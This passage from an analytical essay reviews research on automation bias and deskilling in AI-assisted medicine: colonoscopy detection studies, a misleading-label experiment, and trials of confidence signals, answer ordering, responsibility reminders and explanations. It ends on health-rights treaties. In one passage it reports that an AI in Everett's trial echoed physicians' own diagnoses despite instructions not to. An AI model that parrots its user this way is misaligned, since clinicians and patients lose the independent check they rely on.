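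Both suits were continuing in February 2026, and neither had led to a publicly reported ruling, trial or settlement by early December. The AI Incident Database created an entry for one of the two cases in June, *Incident 1528* (2026), but it cites only the Reuters investigation and an article based on it, so the entry and that article add little independent evidence.

To find out what happened, investigators would need to know what the screen showed at the moment of injury and where the instrument's tip was. A later scan might show the damage, but they would need the system's own records to reconstruct the display. They would also have to compare the software with and without the AI features, using the same instruments and registration. To judge whether AI made TruDi less safe overall, they would need the number of operations performed with each version.

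Proving that the screen was wrong would not prove automation bias. In one of the suits, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, which supplies the brain. If that is correct and the display misled him, he may have had no contrary evidence to discount. In that case, telling surgeons to trust their own judgement over the screen would not have helped him. Checking the display against a known anatomical landmark might have helped, if the check could reveal that kind of error.

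## What repeated reliance does to skill and learning

A surgeon can check a navigation screen against a landmark only if she can still recognise the landmark herself. Long reliance on a machine might weaken abilities like this one, a loss called deskilling. Reliance might also keep clinicians from finding out that the machine is wrong. If doctors use its labels to decide which patients get a drug, they rarely see how the other patients would have done on it, and results that ought to correct their beliefs may seem to confirm them.

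Switching the machine off ends automation bias, because the clinician has no output left to defer to, but it does not immediately reverse deskilling. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* and expect mental skills to fade more than manual ones. They cite a study of pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then used autopilot for most of their careers. The pilots' manual control was rusty but largely intact, while they did much worse at tracking the plane's position and recognising failed instruments. A surgeon might not notice a similar decline, because her assisted operations would still be going well.

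To measure deskilling, researchers need to know how well clinicians would now perform alone if they had never used the machine. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect in this way:

skilling effect = unaided performance after using the machine − unaided performance at the same time without ever having used it

A negative value means deskilling. Nobody can observe both terms for the same doctor, so a study needs a comparable group that never had the machine. Comparing doctors with their own earlier results is easier, but any other change over the same months, such as a heavier workload, can then look like a change in skill.

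### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of deskilling in medicine, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Once the software was introduced, the date of the examination determined whether it was on. The study covered about three months before the introduction and three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new arrangement. The 19 endoscopists who performed the examinations had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

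| Colonoscopies without AI | Before its introduction | After its introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma or cancer found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. A fall of that size would matter to patients, because endoscopists who find more adenomas prevent more cancers.

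The other rows of the table are weaker evidence against a real loss of skill than *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) suggests. It argues that such a loss is hard to square with the lack of a significant decline in adenomas per colonoscopy or in advanced adenomas. But adenomas per colonoscopy fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as the detection rate, and the decline narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas did not fall, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a drop of a fifth. There were also too few cancers to support a conclusion either way.

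Changes in workload and patients are a more serious problem. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They went from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out, and the researchers had no record of this withdrawal time. The later patients were also slightly younger, and the statistical adjustment for age only separated those under 60 from the rest. However, more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, concludes that some confounding probably remains.

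Detection was also lower than before on days when the AI was on, at 25.3%, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI was helping, something else had lowered detection on those days. The cause could have been lost skill, but it could also have been a heavier caseload or patients with fewer adenomas.

Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start. In the UCSF CODEX interview *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique took this to mean that the best performers are most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, with or without AI.

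The speed of the decline is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes over time are unlikely to explain it, because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. But the same argument counts against deskilling. They suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the endoscopists may have kept their skill and merely stopped looking as hard. That would be no better for patients in the meantime, but the doctors could perhaps correct it much faster than a true loss of ability.

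In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that clinicians might instead be reallocating skill. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps could put more effort into exposing every fold of the bowel for it to examine. That would be a sensible division of labour while the software was on, but the study did not measure it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

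### Three years without a decline in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no deskilling over a much longer period. A Japanese centre installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the researchers followed results from 2021 to 2023. They matched similar patients and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them done without AI. The centre's 53 endoscopists worked both with and without the software. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was installed kept improving in colonoscopies without AI. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

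An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, overstates the finding by calling it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. The study had no group of doctors who never used the software, so the better endoscopists might have improved at least as much without it. It covered a single centre and excluded beginners, and the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also attributes the Polish decline mainly to less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was very experienced.

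Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, drew a more worrying conclusion from Okumura's data. Invasive cancers made up 1.8% of findings in the group without AI and 0.7% in the group with it. High-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts endoscopists from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones.

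Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier explanation. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so a doctor would hardly need software to see them. The raw counts also weaken Henry and East's case, with 79 high-grade adenomas found without AI and 72 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each. The published percentages fit these counts only if they are percentages of the lesions found. In that case, the AI group's percentage would be lower partly because the software found more small adenomas. The difference in cancers, 31 against 16, remains in the raw counts and deserves a larger study. However, it concerns what doctors miss while the AI is on, so it provides little evidence about what they can do without it.

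Neither study refutes the other. Both tested doctors who regularly worked without AI, on certain days in Poland and in certain rooms in Japan. The Japanese result is little reassurance for a hospital that leaves the software on all the time, because its doctors would get no such practice.

### Detection across Veterans Affairs hospitals

A much larger American study had the comparison group that the others lacked. Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, used data from the Veterans Health Administration, which equipped randomly selected facilities with detection software. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities still waiting for it.

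The study is good evidence that having the software available raises detection in ordinary practice, but, as Dominitz and colleagues acknowledge, it does not establish whether endoscopists lose skill. They did not know which colonoscopies used AI, so they could not examine the unaided ones separately. If endoscopists used the software in 80% of colonoscopies and their detection rate fell by six points in the rest, as it did in Poland, a rise of 6.75 points in the assisted colonoscopies would still produce the overall gain of 4.2 points.

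The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, according to GI & Hepatology News, *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. That is a reasonable response to the results, but it will leave few of its endoscopists who haven't used the software to compare with those who have. More direct evidence may have to come from trials designed to measure effects on skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites one by Pedersen and colleagues, published this year, on learning and deskilling among endoscopists with different levels of experience.

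Outside colonoscopy, the medical evidence is even thinner. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who plan radiotherapy described getting worse at making and checking plans by hand. One physicist reported always checking the AI but sometimes doubting their own view when it disagreed. These personal accounts cannot show how much skill anyone lost, but they suggest that reliance could wear down confidence as well as ability, which might lead to more reliance.

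### Skills that trainees never acquire

An experienced endoscopist who relies on detection software may lose her skill at spotting polyps, and a trainee who has always worked with the software may never develop that skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) considers the first problem, deskilling, the easier one, because a drop from someone's earlier results is visible and the remedy is to bring back the practice that the software displaced. A trainee has no earlier results for comparison. Her detection rate with the software may look excellent throughout her training, and her supervisors could learn what she can do alone only by switching it off.

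Researchers have rarely tested how trainees perform without AI after using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found that trainees detect more adenomas with AI, but none of the trials tested them afterwards without it. Dominitz asks whether training with AI will teach doctors to look for the software's green boxes instead of polyps.

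A trial with programmers shows why performance during training can mislead. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then a quiz on what they had learned. The group with the assistant averaged 50%, and the other group averaged 67% (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). One short coding task is very different from years of medical training, and the quiz tested understanding of new material without measuring how well the engineers could later work alone.

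Some studies in medicine did not find that assistance harmed learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who began with AI detection later performed better colonoscopies, although the study was retrospective. In surgery, students who practised with the self-stopping drill did not do significantly worse without it, and trainees in *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* kept their advantage in suturing after the guidance was removed. Results may differ partly because of what the machine shows the learner. Guidance that demonstrates an expert's movements gives a trainee something to imitate, whereas a box around a polyp shows her where to look without teaching her how to search.

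### When labels decide who gets treated

Even a clinician whose skills are intact needs feedback to discover that a machine is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would use such feedback. In the study, 105 physicians, with 13 years of experience on average, treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had healed.

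The labels were meaningless because, in both groups, 70% of patients healed if treated and 20% if not. The drug's effectiveness is the difference between these figures, so the right answer on the researchers' 0-to-100 scale was 50 for both groups.

Physicians treated 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The average treatment rates imply roughly these results for one physician:

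| AI's label | Treated | Healed with the drug | Untreated | Healed without it | All who healed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 |
| Low sensitivity | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 |

The last column shows how selective treatment hides the error. More of the "high sensitivity" patients recovered, as the label led her to expect, but only because the physician had given more of them the drug. To find the mistake, she would have to compare treated with untreated patients under each label, which is difficult for the "high sensitivity" group because she left only about three of them untreated. Her rating of nearly 70 for this group may be the share of treated patients who healed, including those who would have healed without the drug. For the other group, where she saw plenty of both outcomes, her rating was almost exactly right.

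Because of the false labels, the average physician also withheld an effective drug from many of the "low sensitivity" patients, leaving about five more of them ill than in the other group.

In a second experiment, 70% of patients healed whether or not they received the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. A new group of 118 physicians gave it to 78.3% of "high sensitivity" patients and 36.8% of "low sensitivity" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively. Missing evidence does not easily explain these ratings this time, because the average physician left 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians who often see treatment followed by recovery come to believe that the treatment caused the recovery. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it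 more highly, although the correlation does not prove that giving it changed their beliefs.

The two groups of patients differed only in their labels, so the labels must have caused the differences in treatment and ratings. It is less clear whether it mattered that an AI had supplied them. The same team had found the same pattern among members of the public using labels not presented as an AI's work, so any authoritative classification may have this effect. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system's reliability did not significantly predict whom they treated.

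The task was also artificial. The physicians knew nothing about a patient except the label, and they were not told whether the AI had been validated. Doctors have good reason to follow established classifications, which usually rest on far more evidence than 60 patients. In a hospital they could consult trials of the drug, but they would also wait longer for results and treat patients who differed in many other ways. The experiments therefore show that immediate feedback may fail to correct a false label, but not how often this happens in practice.

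A hospital that followed the labels strictly would be even less likely to find the error. Suppose it gave the first experiment's drug to every "high sensitivity" patient and to nobody else. It would see 70% of the treated patients recover and 20% of the untreated ones, so the software would look highly accurate. Collecting more data in this way could never show that the labels were meaningless.

### Whether a lost skill matters

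Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, responded to the Polish study by asking whether the loss matters. In Rosenbluth, *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, he points out that since the invention of the stethoscope, most doctors have lost the ability to examine a heart and lungs the way eighteenth-century doctors did. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon, gives a more recent example in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*. He once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery.

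In these examples, better tools made a skill less necessary, which suggests that losing a skill matters only if the machine can be unavailable or wrong. Unavailability is often the easier problem because everyone can see it. A hospital whose polyp detector breaks down can postpone a routine colonoscopy, though a surgeon whose navigation fails halfway through an operation may have to finish without it. In Chehade's example, the transition also took many years, during which some patients still needed a surgeon who could open the abdomen.

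A wrong output comes with no such warning, and the clinician may need the lost skill to recognise it. In the earlier example, the aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the clinician makes 55 errors on the 100 wrong outputs. If her skill faded and she made 70 errors on them, her total would rise from 127 to 142. That is still fewer than the 200 she made before she had the aid, so the hospital would be right to keep it. But she would catch only 30 of the aid's 100 errors, and a hospital that relied on her to catch them would have a much weaker safeguard than it supposed.

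The gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad, also quoted by Rosenbluth, adds that AI differs from a stethoscope because its performance can change as patients and practice change, so people have to keep monitoring it. Macnamara and colleagues accept that a skill may become unnecessary if a machine is nearly perfect in nearly all circumstances. A hospital needs an independent way to find the machine's errors to know whether it is that reliable. The hospital's own treatment results may not reveal those errors if the machine's output determined who was treated.

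## Which countermeasures work

A useful countermeasure must make clinicians reject more wrong outputs without making them reject many more right ones. Persuading clinicians to ignore the machine would end over-reliance, but in the earlier example it would raise the clinician's errors from 127 per 1,000 patients to the 200 she made without the aid. Few trials report rejections of wrong and right outputs separately, so a higher average score often doesn't show whether over-reliance fell.

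General training seems too weak to prevent automation bias. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all taken a course on language models, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, sorts more specific remedies into two groups. Some make people consider the evidence themselves, while others give them more information about the machine, such as the certainty of its answer or the reasons for it.

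### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues tried to show physicians when to be suspicious of AI recommendations. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a numerical rating and a coloured light for each case.

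Three language models from different companies each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour of the light. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it reached 100%, and orange in between.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That score averages all six vignettes, so it does not separate the cues' effects on responses to flawed and sound recommendations. If the cues changed nothing on the three sound recommendations, they raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed recommendations and a loss of five on the sound ones would produce about the same average, and would mean that the cues led to some under-reliance on sound advice.

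The trial also tested both cues together. The light probably had more effect than the general accuracy figure, since Skitka's students knew their aid was fallible and followed it anyway. A general figure gives a physician no reason to check one case more carefully than another.

The light is also a machine output, and it can be wrong. Under the trial's rules, a red light can quite often appear beside good advice. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models rate a recommendation at 85%. The light turns red, even though an accurate rating would mean the advice has an 85% chance of being right. A physician who takes red to mean "wrong" will rely too little on ChatGPT's advice.

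Failing to show a red light beside bad advice is the more dangerous error, and the trial may understate how often this would happen in practice. The researchers inserted the mistakes in the advice, so the three models that rated it were not tested on mistakes ChatGPT had made itself. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which would presumably be less likely to catch its own mistakes. The other two may miss some of the same ones.

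In the earlier example, the clinician gets 8% of cases wrong when the aid is right and 55% when it is wrong. Suppose her error rate on wrong outputs falls to 25% when a light turns red, but rises to 65% when it doesn't, because its absence reassures her. Suppose also that the light turns red for 90 of the 900 right outputs, and that her error rate on those rises from 8% to 20%.

| Wrong outputs that get a red light | Errors on 100 wrong outputs | Errors on 900 right outputs | Total errors |
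|---|---|---|---|
| No light in use | 55 | 72 | 127 |
| 80 of 100 | 33 | 83 | 116 |
| 52 of 100 | 44 | 83 | 127 |
| 20 of 100 | 57 | 83 | 140 |

With these invented figures, a confidence signal helps only if it flags at least about half of the wrong outputs. A hospital should therefore test the signal on the system's actual errors before showing it to anyone.

### Answering before seeing the output

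Another approach is to have the clinician commit to her own answer before seeing the AI's. Everett and colleagues compared the two orders and found no significant difference in overall scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% interval 1.1 to 16), which seems to favour that order.

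However, the AI in that trial scored well above unaided physicians, and nobody planted errors in its advice. When the AI is that much better, almost anything that makes physicians defer to it more will raise their average score. The trial helps show how to get the most from a strong model, but it provides little evidence about how to catch the model's mistakes.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence from experiments with skin conditions, which tested AI assistance on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when a language model explained the suggestion.

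A mammography experiment found much less benefit from having radiologists answer before seeing the AI's grade. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling them. When the AI's grade appeared first, the radiologists followed the wrong grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it appeared after their own reading, they changed a right answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The first figure probably includes some errors the radiologists would have made alone, so answering first may not have protected them at all.

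Answering first also takes time. Everett's physicians spent an average of 57 seconds longer on each case when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. At that rate, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend about half an hour more on them.

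The order in which the physician and the AI answer can influence the AI too. Everett's AI tended to repeat the diagnoses and next steps of physicians who had answered first. The AI's list included everything on the physician's list in 52% of sampled cases when the physician had answered first, compared with 24% when the AI had. Instructing the system to disregard the physician's view did not fully prevent this.

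It would be better for the physician to record her answer and keep it from the AI until the AI has produced its own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests a similar arrangement, with a neutral prompt and separate records of both preliminary judgements, as a hypothesis that still needs testing. This should at least make agreement between the two more informative, since the AI could not be repeating the physician's answer.

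Having clinicians answer before they see the AI's output also helps a hospital worried about deskilling. Each first answer gives the clinician some practice without AI, and the accumulated answers show how well she performs alone. Patients still benefit from the AI because she consults it afterwards.

This is harder with software that works live, such as a polyp detector. A hospital could schedule some sessions without the software, as the Japanese endoscopists had, though their study cannot show that these sessions preserved their skills. Patients in such sessions would lose the software's help. If the software raises adenoma detection by the 4.2 points seen in the Veterans Affairs hospitals, turning it off for one colonoscopy in ten would lower the overall rate by about 0.4 points. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this loss, though doctors cannot learn from a recording how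 to move the endoscope.

### A reminder when doctor and machine disagree

Clinicians might check more carefully if they felt more responsible for the result. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a trial published in July 2026. They recruited licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases and saw GPT-5.2's advice and reasoning after each diagnosis. Physicians could revise a diagnosis only if it differed from GPT-5.2's advice.

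The groups differed only in what they read about responsibility. One group received no statement. Another read that the physician bore full responsibility, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. In the fourth group, a reminder about accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed, which Liu and Wu call a dynamic responsibility structure.

| Responsibility statement | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
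|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The dynamic structure raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no statement (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference, but the groups were so small that the trial could have missed an effect of several points in either direction. The fall in accuracy in the equal group could be due to chance.

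Physicians in the dynamic group accepted the AI's reasoning and revised their diagnoses more often than those who read no statement. The reminder may therefore have helped mostly by getting them to take good advice, not by making them more sceptical of the AI. If so, it reduced under-reliance rather than over-reliance. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right or give separate results for right and wrong advice, so the trial cannot show whether this is what happened.

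The equal group makes the result harder to interpret because it revised its answers about as often as the dynamic group but had the lowest accuracy of any group. Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility may have made physicians less careful about which advice to accept, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. With 24 people in each group, some of the difference may also be due to chance.

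The improvement in confidence also calls for caution. A gap as small as 0.04 is plausible only if the researchers compared each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy. A physician who is 70% confident about every case and right in seven of ten would have no gap, but she could not use her confidence to identify which three answers to recheck.

A reminder triggered by disagreement also does not appear when the doctor and the machine make the same mistake. Shared mistakes were common in the Spanish simulation, even when physicians could not see the assistant's suggestion. The reminder adds very little work when it appears, but Liu and Wu warn that clinicians may stop noticing it, as they do with other frequent alerts.

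### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An explanation can help a clinician decide whether to check an output. If a heat map shows that software graded a mammogram as suspicious because of an old scar, a radiologist who recognises the scar has a reason to reject the grade. Pesapane's experiment tested this in a round held at least a month after the radiologists had read the same images with AI alone.

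With heat maps, the share of readings in which the radiologists followed wrong AI grades fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the AI answered first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when the radiologists answered first. On examinations with unaltered AI grades, their accuracy with heat maps was 90.1%, compared with 86.2% when they worked alone. This suggests that the heat maps did not cause serious under-reliance on the AI, although a comparison with AI grades shown without maps would be fairer.

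These results are more encouraging than those of Jabbour's experiment, where heat maps brought no significant improvement, but the benefit may well be smaller in practice. The radiologists saw the heat maps last, after they had already seen every image twice. The group was also very small, with only six readers. After statistical adjustment, the odds of following a wrong grade that appeared first fell by 44%, which would reduce the rate from 36.1% to about 24% rather than 17.8%.

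How the researchers created the errors may matter even more. They changed the AI's grade, but if the heat map still reflected its original analysis, the two would sometimes have conflicted. A radiologist could have noticed a worrying grade beside an unremarkable map. When the software makes a real error, the grade and the map come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

An explanation can make a wrong output more persuasive because it looks like extra evidence, even though it often repeats the same error. A physician who gives weight to both the diagnosis and its rationale counts the same evidence twice, much as the radiologists in Agarwal's study did.

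Even links to outside sources do not solve this problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources in each answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

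| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the AI's right answer after being wrong | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to look for a supporting source, because the system was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found one and 65.8% of the others. But when the physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. Hospitals often tell physicians to check an AI's sources, but doing so did not prevent these errors.

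The comparison does not isolate the effect of citations. Every physician saw them, and some may have judged a source supportive because the answer already convinced them. Misleading sources may also be more common on difficult questions. The 48 cases in the bottom row are too few for a precise estimate, though the difference between 92% and 35% is too large to dismiss as chance.

The form of an explanation also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis only, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The other two formats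 did not improve it significantly.

Spitzer and colleagues' data on wrong diagnoses give little support to their conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice in 30.4% of cases and the plain diagnosis in 30.6%. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%), so part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. When the researchers kept only cases where the model did equally well in every format, that advantage was no longer significant.

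Radiologists did worst with wrong advice when it came as a ranked list. When the list's first diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, they chose that diagnosis 80% of the time. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too soon. Perhaps the four weaker alternatives made the first diagnosis seem to have won a fair comparison. The list's first diagnosis was also wrong more often, in 35% of cases, and the additional errors may have been in cases that also mislead radiologists.

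The effect of an explanation depends partly on what the reader already knows. According to Columbia DBMI, language-model explanations in Xu's experiments raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced physicians' accuracy held steady under wrong advice, while medical students deferred to it more than the physicians did. Trainees may have little evidence beyond the explanation, whereas specialists can test it against what they know.

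### Making clinicians stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are interventions that interrupt the quick acceptance of an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, traces them to medicine and aviation and lists checklists, diagnostic time-outs and a required alternative hypothesis as examples. It describes earlier research in which people had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. They over-relied on the AI less than people who saw standard explanations, but the versions that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating.

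If a forced pause takes 30 seconds and a radiologist reads 100 images a day, the pauses take up 50 minutes of her day, and she will soon learn to click through them. Pauses make more sense for decisions where an error would do great harm. LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026) reports that, in a letter to *NEJM AI*, Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda proposed mandatory review of high-risk decisions, along with independent audits and stress tests before deployment. They prefer such rules to more training, which they think can make doctors less vigilant by making them feel competent.

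The proposed countermeasures are sensible, but their stated aim of making doctors more distrustful is too one-sided. A doctor who must always list reasons why the AI could be wrong, and never reasons why she could be, may end up rejecting good advice. It would be fairer to ask her which finding would distinguish the AI's diagnosis from her own. If she can then look for that finding, she gets new evidence for or against the AI's diagnosis, which general suspicion would not give her.

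### What could work during an operation

None of these trials took place in an operating theatre. Surgeons have time for most of the measures before an operation. A surgeon can, for instance, write down her estimate of the patient's risk before opening a calculator, or take a minute to compare her plan with the software's. Once she is drilling near an artery, she cannot read a paragraph of reasoning or type in her own opinion, so the measures would have to take another form during surgery.

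| Measure | Possible form during surgery | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signal | A warning when two independent measurements of the instrument's position disagree | A signal that relies on one registration will miss a knocked marker |
| Answering first | The surgeon names the landmark she is touching before she looks at the screen | She needs a landmark she can recognise |
| Reminder at disagreement | A colleague speaks up when the tissue and the screen do not match | The colleague has to notice and be willing to interrupt |
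| Explanation | The screen shows when the team last checked the registration, and where | It adds to a crowded display |
| Forced pause | A compulsory accuracy check before each critical step | It interrupts the operation |

Research outside AI gives some support for teamwork. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings*, a systematic review, cites evidence that building effective teams reduces anchoring and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But a colleague watching the same faulty screen may make the same mistake as the surgeon, so it would help if someone watched the tissue instead.

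The most promising measure requires the surgeon to pause before a critical step and give her own answer before seeing the machine's. She touches a landmark, says what it is and only then looks at the screen. If she looked first, the displayed position might influence what she thought she was touching. She should repeat this at several landmarks, although it will not reveal every fault.

Unlike a general warning, checking the screen against anatomical landmarks can correct both too much trust in the system and too little. If they match, the surgeon has better grounds for relying on the screen where the anatomy is hidden, and if they don't, she can find the fault before acting on it. The team should agree beforehand to stop and register the patient again if there is a mismatch, so that she does not have to decide during the operation whether a three-millimetre discrepancy is acceptable.

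## What the right to protection of health requires

A hospital can require surgeons to check the navigation screen against anatomical landmarks before every critical step. Whether the state must make hospitals do this depends partly on the right to protection of health, which is a patient's right to have the state protect and provide for her health. The right mainly binds states, so a patient who wants to sue a surgeon or a software company needs national liability law. But the right affects what rules the state must have for hospitals, including private ones, and what must happen after an injury.

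Much of the right consists of positive obligations, which are duties to act to secure a right, not merely to refrain from violating it. The main health treaties predate modern medical AI, and the judgments discussed below all concern ordinary medical care. Conclusions about AI therefore rest partly on inferences, some much better supported than others.

### Four treaties

One of the four main treaties is a United Nations treaty. The other three come from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. The Council of Europe's guide for government officials, the *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), explains how they apply to health care.

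| Provision | What it asks of states | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| European Social Charter, Article 11 | Remove the causes of ill health as far as possible; provide health advice and education; prevent disease and accidents | European Committee of Social Rights |
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Article 12 | Work towards the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health | A UN committee of experts |
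| European Convention on Human Rights, Articles 2 and 8 | Protect life (Article 2) and physical and psychological integrity (Article 8) | European Court of Human Rights |
| Oviedo Convention, Articles 3 and 4 | Provide equitable access to care of appropriate quality; ensure that care meets professional standards | No court of its own, though the European Court refers to it |

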